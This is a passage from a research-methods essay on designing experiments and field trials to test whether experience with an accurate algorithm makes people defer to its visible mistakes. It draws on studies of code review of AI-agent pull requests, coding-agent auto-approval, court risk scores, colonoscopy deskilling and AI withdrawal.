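In the two arms with a score, the experimenter spreads the errors evenly, with one in every 20 files in the 95% arm and six in every 20 in the 70% arm. The errors fall on ordinary files, where the evidence is mixed. If they fell on files with obvious contradictions, people in the 70% arm would get more practice at spotting contradictions, and the experimenter could not separate the effect of that practice from the effect of lower trust.

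The four false scores are all 9s on sound applications. They appear on files from a pool of 16 in which the papers clearly contradict a high score, such as the file with the duplicated payslip. Each participant sees eight files from the pool, four with a false 9 and four with a correct low score. The other 12 files in the block are ordinary and have correct scores. The evidence against two of the false scores is on the screen, and the evidence against the other two is in an attachment one click away.

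Participants can decide as quickly as they like. The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* required people to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, which helps to keep them attentive. A minimum time here would hide the complacency that this experiment is meant to detect.

Before the main study, 60 other people judge the pool of 16 files without seeing a score and say how sure they are of each answer. This pilot measures how often people would mark the files for investigation without the score.

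### Two contrasts

The experience contrast is the rate at which participants in the 95% arm follow false scores minus the rate in the first-time arm. It estimates the habituation effect and tests whether deference rises with experience. The accuracy contrast is the 95% arm's rate minus the 70% arm's, and it tests whether the algorithm's good performance causes the rise. The forecasts test whether trust rises.

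The hypothesis is supported only if both contrasts are positive, because using any score could make the first positive, and distrust of the poor algorithm could make the second positive.

One first-time arm can serve as the comparison for both algorithms, because its members judge the 100 files unaided and then see the same 20 scores in the test block for either comparison. The experimenter would need to split the arm by algorithm if the instructions stated each algorithm's accuracy or if the test scores differed between algorithms.

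### How many people

The sample size calculation starts with a guess about how often newcomers follow a false score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed wrong advice on used-car prices in 56% to 65% of cases, depending on how the AI presented it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors decided wrongly 66% of the time and participants recruited through Prolific 75.5% of the time, though some of these decisions would have been wrong anyway. The one-line hints used by Jones and colleagues led 6% to 25% of people to give up a confident, correct answer. For newcomers who see clear evidence and a bare score, 30% is a reasonable guess. The experimenter wants to detect a rise to 40%.

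The usual approximation for comparing two proportions, set out in *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials*, gives the number of independent decisions per arm. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, it is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353.

But four decisions by one person are not independent, because someone who follows one false score is more likely to follow the next. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the correction, called the design effect, for students taught in the same group. It works equally well for decisions by the same person:

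design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1) = 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6,

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.2 means that people's long-run rates of following false scores have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points around the average of 30%. The experiment then needs 353 × 1.6 = 565 decisions per arm. At four each, that is 142 people.

Testing two contrasts raises the risk of at least one false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, tests each contrast at 2.5% instead of 5%. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.24 and the required sample to 172 people per arm. In the analysis, the experimenter can use Holm's method, which compares the smaller p-value with 0.025 and, if it is below that, compares the larger one with 0.05. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) planned its sample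 in the same cautious way, using Bonferroni in the power calculation and naming Holm as the method to use in practice.

Akbulut and colleagues lost 9.75% of the people who completed the first of their five sessions. Reviewing benefits files for an hour may be duller than talking about one's friends, so the experimenter expects up to 15% to drop out. That means recruiting 203 people per arm (172/0.85, rounded up), or 609 in total.

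The required sample size depends on several guesses. If the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.4 instead of 0.2, each arm needs 236 people to finish, not 172. With a correlation of 0.2, planting eight errors instead of four would reduce the number only from 172 to 129, because extra decisions by the same person add less information than decisions by new people. It would also require a test block twice as long or an algorithm that is wrong 40% of the time.

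The accuracy contrast may also be smaller than the experience contrast. If newcomers follow 30% of false scores, people in the 70% arm follow 34% and people in the 95% arm follow 40%, the accuracy contrast is only 6 points, and detecting it would take 491 people per arm. An experimenter who expects a difference that small should recruit more people or accept that the experiment may not show why deference rose.

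Simulation is a good check on these formulas. The experimenter simulates a few thousand data sets with the expected rates, analyses each one as planned and counts how often the analysis finds the effect. To reproduce a correlation of 0.2, the experimenter should give people's tendencies to follow false scores a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the log-odds scale.

### Adding a human adviser

Testing whether deference rises more with an algorithm than with an equally good human takes four groups, newcomers and experienced people with each adviser. Because the variances of all four groups add up, each group must be twice as large:

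(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.45 / 0.1² × 1.6 / 4 ≈ 283.

Here 0.45 is the sum of 0.3 × 0.7 and 0.4 × 0.6, assumed to be the same for both advisers. Four groups of 283 make 1,132 people, compared with 284 for testing a single 10-point rise. Even 1,132 people are enough only if the rise is at least 10 points larger for the algorithm than for the consultant. If deference rises by 10 points with the algorithm and 5 with the consultant, each group needs about 1,100 people. Few experimenters can afford that many participants, so it makes sense to test first whether deference rises with an algorithm.

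### The statistical model

The main analysis uses each decision on a file with a false score. The outcome is 1 if the participant marks the file for investigation and 0 if not. A logistic regression models the log-odds of marking it for person i and file j as

a + b₉₅·(95% arm) + b₇₀·(70% arm) + g·(score on the first ten files) + uᵢ + vⱼ.

The first-time arm is the baseline, so b₉₅ is the experience contrast and b₉₅ − b₇₀ is the accuracy contrast. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ account for differences in how often people follow the algorithm and how many people each file misleads. A rise from 30% to 40% multiplies the odds by 1.56, but few readers think in odds, so the experimenter should convert the estimates to percentage points.

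Differences between files can be large. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* fitted a similar model to whether people's decisions were correct and found a standard deviation of 0.93 between used-car listings on the log-odds scale. If the benefits files varied as much around a typical rate of 30%, people would follow the false score 14% of the time for a file one standard deviation below the typical file and 52% of the time for a file one standard deviation above it. Every file must therefore appear equally often in each arm.

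The same model estimated almost no difference between people, but the benefits experiment still needs to account for the correlation within each person. The used-car AI was right on 75% of listings, so someone who followed it more readily would make more correct decisions on those listings and fewer on the rest. Large differences in readiness to follow could therefore partly cancel out in a measure of correct decisions. They would not cancel out in the benefits experiment, because its main analysis includes only cases with wrong scores.

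Models of this kind sometimes fail to fit. In two of their tests, Jones and colleagues had to drop the term for differences between questions. The experimenter should therefore specify a substitute model in advance, such as a regression with a separate constant for each file and standard errors that allow for repeated decisions by the same person.

A simpler way to estimate acceptance, used in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), is to divide the change that advice produces by the largest change it could have produced. If 10% of the pilot group mark the files unaided and 30% of newcomers mark them after seeing a false 9, the false score has raised marking by 20 of a possible 90 percentage points, or 22%. If 40% mark them after seeing it, the estimate is 33%. *Beyond AI advice* sets the result to zero when people moved away from the advice. Here it is better to keep negative values, because replacing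 them with zero would make random variation look like deference.

### Registering the decision rule

The experimenter publishes the plan, with a date, before collecting data. The rule for the main outcome is:

- Deference rises if the experience contrast is positive and passes Holm's test.
- Good performance is a cause of higher deference if the accuracy contrast is also positive and passes.
- A contrast is too small to matter if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10 points.
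- If a contrast neither passes Holm's test nor lies within those bounds, the question remains open.

The tests are two-sided because deference could fall. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, it seemed to fall among self-rated experts who always received advice.

The third rule is an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. A non-significant result alone cannot show that an effect is absent, because the study may have been too small to detect it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

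Lakens gives the example of an experiment in which exposure to organic food seemed to make people's moral judgements harsher. A replication with 184 people found a nonsignificant difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The data also ruled out differences larger than 0.384 points, the smallest the researchers had decided to look for, which was a much stronger reason to doubt the original finding than the lack of significance.

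For one comparison, Lakens checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies within the bounds. This experiment has two contrasts, so it uses a stricter 95% interval. If people in both arms follow about 30% of false scores, the interval extends about 6 points either way, so an estimated contrast must be within about 4 points of zero to count as too small to matter. With 172 people per arm, the experiment would reach that conclusion about 78% of the time if experience had no effect.

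The choice of a 10-point bound needs to be justified. Suppose an office handles 10,000 files a year with a 95% accurate algorithm, and staff could recognise all 500 wrong scores. If the rate at which staff defer to wrong scores rose by 10 points, they would make 50 more avoidable mistakes a year. An office that considers 25 too many needs a 5-point bound, which requires about 700 people per arm. When there is no practical basis for choosing a bound, Lakens recommends using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect.

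An effect can also be real but too small to matter. In a very large experiment, a rise of 4 points with an interval from 1 to 7 would pass Holm's test and also lie within the bounds. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a related procedure, three-sided testing, which tests whether an effect lies below, within or above the bounds. This procedure could show that a rise is larger than 10 points, which a test against zero cannot do.

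The plan should also specify what happens if recruitment falls short. Kovach and colleagues registered a target of 200 to 300 people per treatment for their photograph experiment and ended with 188 and 189.

### People who leave

Everyone who reaches the test block stays in their assigned arm, even if they ignored the score or admit to using a chatbot. People in the first-time arm have more reason to look for outside help, so excluding those who did could leave the arms with different kinds of people. A second analysis can exclude them to see whether the result changes. Including them should shrink the measured effect only slightly. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help on 10% of submissions, ten times the rate they observed, reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations.

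People who leave before the test block have no outcome to analyse, but the experimenter can calculate how different they would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose 172 of 203 people finish in each arm, and finishers follow 43% of false scores in the 95% arm and 30% in the first-time arm. Across everyone assigned, the difference would disappear only if the 31 who left the 95% arm would have followed false scores at a rate 72 percentage points lower than the 31 who left the first-time arm, which is hard to believe. A smaller gap would be enough if the difference between finishers were only 5 points, or if many more people left.

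### Four possible results

The table gives four invented sets of results, each with 172 people per arm. Each cell in the second and third columns gives three figures, for the first-time, 70% and 95% arms in that order. The contrasts are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Result | Scores expected to be right, out of 20 | False scores followed | Experience contrast | Accuracy contrast |
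|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and deference rise | 13.0, 13.9, 17.9 | 30%, 32%, 43% | 13 (7 to 19) | 11 (5 to 17) |
| Only trust rises | 13.0, 13.9, 17.9 | 30%, 29%, 31% | 1 (−5 to 7) | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| Only deference rises | 13.0, 13.1, 13.2 | 30%, 41%, 42% | 12 (6 to 18) | 1 (−6 to 8) |
| Neither clearly rises | 13.0, 12.8, 13.3 | 30%, 30%, 35% | 5 (−1 to 11) | 5 (−1 to 11) |

The experiment supports the first three claims in the hypothesis if people who work with the accurate algorithm come to trust it more and follow more of its visible mistakes, and people who work with the poor algorithm do not. This result would not show that a human adviser with the same record would have less effect. It also would not show that trust caused the deference, because the experimenter varies the algorithm's accuracy but does not vary trust separately.

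If only trust rises, people have learned how good the algorithm is without letting that override clear evidence. Both intervals then lie within the 10-point bounds, so the experimenter can say any effect on these files is too small to matter. People may still defer more on doubtful files, where deferring makes sense. If they also follow more of the correct scores on the 12 ordinary files, experience has probably helped them.

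If only deference rises, working with a score seems to have made people follow it, whatever its quality. Tiredness cannot explain this, because the first-time arm judged just as many files. Habit could explain it, and so could a lack of practice at reading files unaided. Accuracy may still matter, because people in the 70% and 95% arms expected almost the same performance, so the experiment cannot show how they would respond to a difference they noticed.

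The last result is largely inconclusive about deference. The estimates are positive but could be due to chance, and the intervals extend beyond 10 points, so a rise large enough to matter remains possible. The experimenter should not report that experience has no effect. Adding participants until the result became significant would make a false finding more likely, so the experimenter should register a new, larger experiment instead.

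### Does the rise exceed what the record warrants?

Even in the first result, some of the 13-point rise could be reasonable, and the Bayesian benchmark helps to estimate how much. Newcomers expected 13 of 20 scores to be right, or 65%. If a newcomer gives that belief the same weight as ten observed cases and then sees 95 correct scores in 100, she should raise her estimate to (6.5 + 95)/110, or about 92%. If her mistakes are independent of the algorithm's and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should follow the score only when she is less than 92% sure of her own answer.

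The pilot measures how often that happens. Suppose that, without a score, people mark the file or are less than 65% sure that it is sound in 12% of cases, and mark it or are less than 92% sure in 15%. The algorithm's record then justifies a rise of only 3 percentage points, because most people who read these files are nearly certain of the answer.

This comparison should use only the false scores with the evidence on the screen, because someone who did not open an attachment may have sensibly decided to save time. Suppose deference on the on-screen files rose by 12 points, with an interval from 4 to 20. Subtracting 3 leaves an excess of 9 points, with an interval from 1 to 17, if the pilot is large enough to treat its figures as exact. The experimenter could then say that experience made people defer more than the record warranted, although the excess might be small.

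The comparison uses the rise in how often people follow false scores as they gain experience, because newcomers already exceed the benchmark. They follow 30% of false scores, when the benchmark would allow 12%. Something other than experience with this algorithm must explain that gap, such as careless reading or a general trust in computers.

### What could sink the study

If newcomers already follow 90% of false scores, experience can add at most 10 percentage points, so a rise would be hard to detect. The second experiment by Jones and colleagues had this problem because about 90% of people switched to the assistant's answer whatever its track record. Skilled participants can cause the opposite problem by catching every error, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* excluded professional car dealers to avoid results near the limit. Before the main study, the experimenter should give the test block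 to about 50 newcomers and change the files if they follow fewer than 20% or more than 50% of the false scores.

Participants may guess the purpose. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, gave volunteers only a broad description of the study and asked them afterwards what they thought it was about. It also cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 people, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the effects. That is only partly reassuring here, because people who realise that some scores are false have an obvious reason to defer to the algorithm less. They are also more likely to realise it in the 95% arm, where the algorithm suddenly gets worse, than in the 70% arm, where it gets slightly better. Suspicion would then lower deference more in the 95% arm and hide a real rise in deference there.

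To detect this, the experimenter compares how many people in each arm say they suspected false scores. *Can Humans Detect AI?* planned to filter out people who guessed its purpose, but if suspicion differs between arms, removing suspicious people would make the arms less comparable. It is better to keep everyone and separately analyze each person's decision on the first false score they saw. With one decision per person, that estimate is accurate only to about 10 points either way, so it can reveal only a large distortion.

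Unequal dropout would undo the random assignment, and the first-time arm is likely to lose the most people because its participants work unaided. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their groups (p = 0.22), but everyone in their study had a chatbot. If 45 people leave the first-time arm and 20 leave the 95% arm, the experimenter should compare the remaining participants' scores on the first ten files. Similar scores would be reassuring but would not prove that the groups still match, since patience also affects who stays.

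Planted errors can be too obvious. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate after it failed an easy task than after it failed a hard one. A single absurd score could make people distrust the next three. Two comparisons reveal the problem. If newcomers mark the files hardly more often than the pilot group did without a score, the false scores mislead almost nobody. If 30% of people follow the first false score they see and only 10% follow the fourth, the first one probably made people suspect the others.

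## Workplace evidence and how to run the test there

An online experiment can hold the task and the algorithm constant, but participants use the tool for only an hour or two and never again. At work, people use the same system for months while they have other work to do. Records of programmers who supervise AI agents show that they approve more of the agents' work as they gain experience. The records do not show whether good experiences with the agents cause this increase, or whether programmers also follow more bad advice.

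### Reviewing code that AI agents write

On GitHub, a website for sharing code, programmers propose a change by opening a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. AI agents now open pull requests too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The study covered 11,429 of these reviews over about seven months of 2025.

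Between the earlier and later periods of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% of all reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. When every reviewer counts equally, the rise in approval is 6.1 percentage points. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

The paper also reports a much larger rise of 14.5 points, from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last, when reviews are ordered by how many the reviewer had already done. This figure is less reliable because the last tenth may consist mainly of reviews by heavy reviewers. Half of the 400 people did 17 reviews or fewer, while 52 did at least 50. Suppose 350 occasional reviewers always approve 28% of pull requests and 50 heavy reviewers always approve 42%. The approval rate would be about 30% for first reviews and 42% for hundredth reviews, which only heavy reviewers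 reach, even though no one's own approval rate had changed.

Comparing earlier and later periods avoids this problem because each person contributes to both. The larger figure also compares the two ends of the scale. The average rises by about 7 points, from 29.3% across the first five tenths to 36.7% across the last five.

Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments, down from 1.01 per review to 0.79. That figure again compares the first and last tenths, but the fall was also significant within reviewers (p = 0.0014). People whose approval rate rose more tended to cut their comments more. Yu, Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of habit, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely as before. But a good record is a reason to check less, as the caseworker's sums showed. Fewer comments also need not mean less checking, because a reviewer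 who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong has little to write.

Better agents could explain the whole pattern. All four main agents were updated during 2025, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming lenient with everyone, but it is also consistent with the agents improving.

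The researchers tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time by fitting a statistical model to each reviewer's record. Experience predicted approval, and the date hardly did. But each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and a typical record of 17 reviews is too short to separate the two well. The study is good evidence that reliance rose, but it cannot show that deference rose too, because nobody knows how many of the extra approvals went to code that the reviewer should have rejected.

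### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

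Anthropic interprets this as a different kind of oversight, in which experienced users no longer approve routine steps but still monitor the work. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt the agent because they can stop it by refusing the next step, whereas users who let it run have to watch and step in.

The figures are almost as consistent with users overseeing the agent less. If refusals at the approval prompt do not count as interruptions, some of the rise in interruptions comes from the change of method, and users may be stopping the agent less often overall. Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Anthropic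 adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

To choose between the two readings, a researcher would need to know what share of the agent's serious mistakes people catch. Suppose the agent makes 100 such mistakes in 10,000 turns, and new users, who approve each step, catch 60 of them. If experienced users also catch 60, they have changed their method without losing protection, but if they catch 20, their oversight has become much weaker. They could interrupt 9% of turns in either case, so the interruption rate alone can't show which reading is right.

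### Why usage records cannot settle the question

People who like a tool keep using it, so the experienced users in a company's records differ from the beginners. Anthropic's figures, published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 new users approve automatically in 10% of their sessions and the other 250 do so in 50%, which makes an average of 20%. If 50 of the first group and 150 of the second reach their 750th session, the average among those who remain is 40%, twice the original rate, even though no one has changed their behaviour.

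Following the same people over time solves that problem, but their tools still improve. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, rather than because they had become complacent.

People also change what they use a tool for. When Anthropic examined the actions that agents took through its service for software developers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. A user who moved from simple to complex tasks would seem to be supervising less, even if they supervised each kind of task as much as before. Claude Code also starts everyone on manual approval, so some of the later shift to automatic approval may come from people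 who wanted it all along and took a while to switch it on.

Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the records contain, and even then only for some of them. The records rarely include the quality of each piece of advice or the reason someone stopped using the tool. A trial that assigns experience at random can make a fair comparison without this information.

### A risk score in court

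Random assignment at work does not help answer this question unless it varies people's experience with the algorithm. The pretrial trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised cases rather than judges. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person who came before the judge. The assessment consists of two scores from 1 to 6, for the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. Staff gave the judge a printout of it, with a recommendation, only if the case number was even.

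The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. The judge released people on a signed promise to return, without requiring cash, in 74.4% of cases with a score and 74.8% of cases without one. Providing the score therefore made little difference overall, at least when the judge saw it in only half of cases.

Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over by checking whether the judge became harsher or milder when more of the cases on the previous court date had come with a score. They found no sign of it (p = 0.71) but advise caution. In their simulations, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the odds of a harsher decision were 2.72 times as high after a date with scores in every case as after a date with none. For a judge who requires cash in 25% of cases, that means a rise to about 48%.

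The test also provides little evidence about deference because it measured changes in harshness. A judge who had come to follow the score more closely would be harsher with high-scoring defendants and milder with low-scoring ones, and these changes could cancel out. In addition, the test covered only the previous court date, while a habit may take months to form.

Raji and Liu note that only one judge took part, so there was no one with more or less experience to compare with. They point to a design from economics in which researchers first assign whole groups to different levels of treatment and then assign individuals within them. In a court, some judges might see scores in a quarter of their cases, some in half and some in all. If judges who see more scores follow them more readily in otherwise similar cases, exposure has changed their behaviour.

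Researchers have since run a second randomised trial of the same assessment, in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses data from that trial, points out that a judge who does not require cash bail has not necessarily set the defendant free. Any trial of this kind therefore needs to record the judge's decision separately from what happens afterwards, and use the decision to measure deference.

### Skill in colonoscopy

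Doctors who use AI for months may also get worse at working without it, which would give them a reason to defer more. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Four Polish centres introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with those done without it in the three months after.

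The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

Whether a doctor had AI depended on the date, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed. For example, women made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one, and sedation became more common. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), but other differences may have affected the result. The study did not report how long doctors spent examining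 the bowel, which affects how much they find.

*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or a trend over time could have contributed. All four centres introduced the system between 25 November and 14 December 2021, so the researchers had no centre without it for comparison that winter. If two centres had waited until spring, the researchers could have compared them with the two already using it.

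A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after their access to AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
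|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The differences between the first and last columns could easily be due to chance. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, with no comparison group. The inexperienced doctors averaged about 17 months between the first and last phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

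Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether, so the effect may fade once people go back to working alone. This is possible, but the studies also used different systems and counted different growths. Neither properly estimates the effect on skill, which would require a comparison with doctors who never had the AI over the same period. Neither study measured how often doctors followed the AI's mistakes.

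### Introducing a tool in stages

An employer who is about to introduce an algorithm can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning when each worker starts using it. In the benefits office, a third of the caseworkers could get the score in January, a third in April and a third in July.

| Group | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Score shown | Score shown | Score shown |
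| Second | Score hidden | Score shown | Score shown |
| Third | Score hidden | Score hidden | Score shown |

At the start of July, the first group has six months of experience, the second has three and the third has none. All three see scores from the same system on files from the same month. If the first group follows more wrong scores than the third, the difference is the habituation effect. Comparing the second group with the other two shows whether most of the change came early. An employer who can also take the score away from some people could use the double wedge. Internet companies have used similar delayed starts. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* cites work by Hohnhold and colleagues, who measured how people's responses to online advertisements change as they see more of them.

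The system should score every file from January, including those of caseworkers who can't see the score yet, and store the result. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment. It shows how often caseworkers mark a file with a wrong 9 when they can't see the score, which is the baseline for measuring the score's influence. The court staff in Wisconsin could have supplied the same information, because they calculated the assessment for odd-numbered cases too. In a hospital, the plan should also state when a hidden warning is so serious that someone has to act on it.

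The algorithm should stay the same until the trial ends. If the supplier has to update it, the office should record which version produced each score and run a fixed set of, say, 500 closed files through every version to measure how much the accuracy changed.

Managers also have to avoid giving the hardest files to the people who have used the score longest. Allocating files at random prevents this. If that isn't practical, the office can at least use a rule that ignores the groups, such as order of arrival. Everyone should start with the same default settings. As in the online experiment, caseworkers who never open the score stay in their randomly assigned group.

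Drawing lots by team keeps talk about the scores within a group, but it takes many more people. For a single comparison, the online experiment needed 353 independent decisions per group, or 142 people with four decisions each. Now suppose the office assigns teams of ten. Each decision belongs with three others by the same person, with a correlation of 0.2, and 36 by teammates, with a correlation of 0.05. The design effect becomes

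1 + 3 × 0.2 + 36 × 0.05 = 3.4,

and each group needs 353 × 3.4 ≈ 1,200 decisions, which means about 30 teams, or 300 people. Only a large public body could run that trial. A small office would do better to assign individuals and ask them not to discuss particular scores, and accept that some talk will blur the difference between the groups.

A staged introduction tests whether experience raises deference. It can't show that good performance is the cause, because everyone gets the same algorithm, and no office should deliberately give some applicants a poor one. An office can still randomise what caseworkers learn about the score's record. Some teams might receive a monthly summary of how often the score turned out to be right, while others receive it only after the trial. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people responded to an adviser's record only when they saw the right answers,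 so if confirmed accuracy drives deference, it should grow faster in the teams that get monthly summaries.

### Auditing decisions instead of planting errors

A false 9 on a real application could delay someone's rent money, so the workplace test should not plant errors as the online experiment does. It can use the algorithm's own mistakes instead. If the algorithm is 95% accurate and a caseworker handles forty files a day, about two of those files will have a wrong score, but they are hard to find.

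Auditors can re-examine a sample of files without knowing the score, the caseworker's decision or the group. They establish the right answer. To identify overreliance, they also check whether the caseworker could have recognised it from the papers available at the time.

To find four wrong scores per caseworker in a random sample, auditors would have to examine about 80 files for each caseworker, or 48,000 files for two groups of 300. At ten minutes a file, that would take 8,000 hours. Starting with files on which the score is likely to be wrong takes much less time. Suppose tax records that arrive months later contradict some of the scores, and half of those scores turn out to be mistaken. Auditors then need only eight files per caseworker, which takes 800 hours in total. The result covers only the kinds of error that tax records reveal, so a small random sample is still useful as a check.

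The auditors must not choose files based on what caseworkers did. If they examined only the files that caseworkers had investigated, they would miss every faulty application that a caseworker had approved because of a low score. They would also miss all the deference if they examined only cases where caseworkers disagreed with the score. The analysis should treat wrongly high and wrongly low scores separately, because following a score that is too high leads to a needless investigation, while following one that is too low lets an error through.

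The office must correct any wrong decision the auditors find, but a caseworker who hears about the mistake learns something about the score. If waiting makes no difference to the applicant, the office can hold back this feedback until the trial ends. Otherwise, it should tell caseworkers in every group in the same way and record when it told them.

Researchers can still plant errors in files that no longer affect anyone. Every three months, all caseworkers could spend an hour judging closed files with altered names, a few of which would carry false scores. They would first agree to take part in exercises that may include mistakes. People probably read more carefully when they know it is an exercise, so the exercise would tend to understate how many wrong scores they follow in ordinary work. But if experienced caseworkers follow more wrong scores than newcomers in both the exercise and the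 audit, the finding is much harder to dismiss.

### Taking the tool away from established users

Many employers introduced AI long ago and have no new users left to compare, but they can still randomise who goes without it for a while. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days (306 people) or one day (319 people).

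Having the comparison group abstain for one day was a clever choice, because people who gave up nothing would have known they were the controls and might have answered differently or been less willing to stay. Everyone agreed to abstain, installed the same browser extension and answered the same surveys. The researchers also balanced the groups on how heavily people used ChatGPT and how old their accounts were.

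The extension blocked 36 addresses of common AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including any sent from other devices. Among people who finished the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group had complied fully. Comparing the groups as assigned will therefore usually understate the effect of complete withdrawal. Analysing only those who complied would be worse, because people who can manage two weeks without AI probably depended on it less to begin with.

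Unequal dropout was a larger problem. In the fourteen-day group, 86% finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Money may be the reason, since participants could earn $80 for abstaining for two weeks but only $5.71 for one day. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropout, and the results were similar. An employer can avoid the imbalance by measuring decisions that staff make as part of their job instead of relying on a survey.

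The trial measured loneliness and social contact, not trust or deference. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), and people met others in person more often. Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group reported considerably less AI use than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly. Fewer people shared their records than answered the survey, so a difference may have gone undetected. Still, self-reports alone would have made the change look more certain than it was, which matters for anyone who plans to measure reliance.

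To measure deference, an experimenter would let everyone use the tool on day 15 and give them the same cases, some with wrong advice that they could recognise as wrong. If people who had spent the previous two weeks without the tool follow less of the wrong advice than people who had used it almost continuously, recent use was sustaining deference. The experimenter could also have some people from each group do the cases without the tool. If those who had just spent two weeks working without it do better, practice has restored some of their skill.

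Both comparisons are between long-term users, so they measure the effect of a break, not the effect of the earlier years of use. Someone who has relied on AI for two years may keep the habit through two weeks without it, so finding no difference would not show that experience had no effect. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded those who relied on it most. An employer could include more of them by making the period without AI part of the job, as long as the work is safe without it.

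Before several hundred employees lose access to language models for two weeks, a small pilot can show their employer whether people can work without them, which tasks they would struggle to finish, and where they would be tempted to use the models anyway. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten South Korean office workers went without language models for four working days and wrote at least five diary entries a day about the moments when they wanted to use one. Such a study can't estimate an effect because it has no comparison group.
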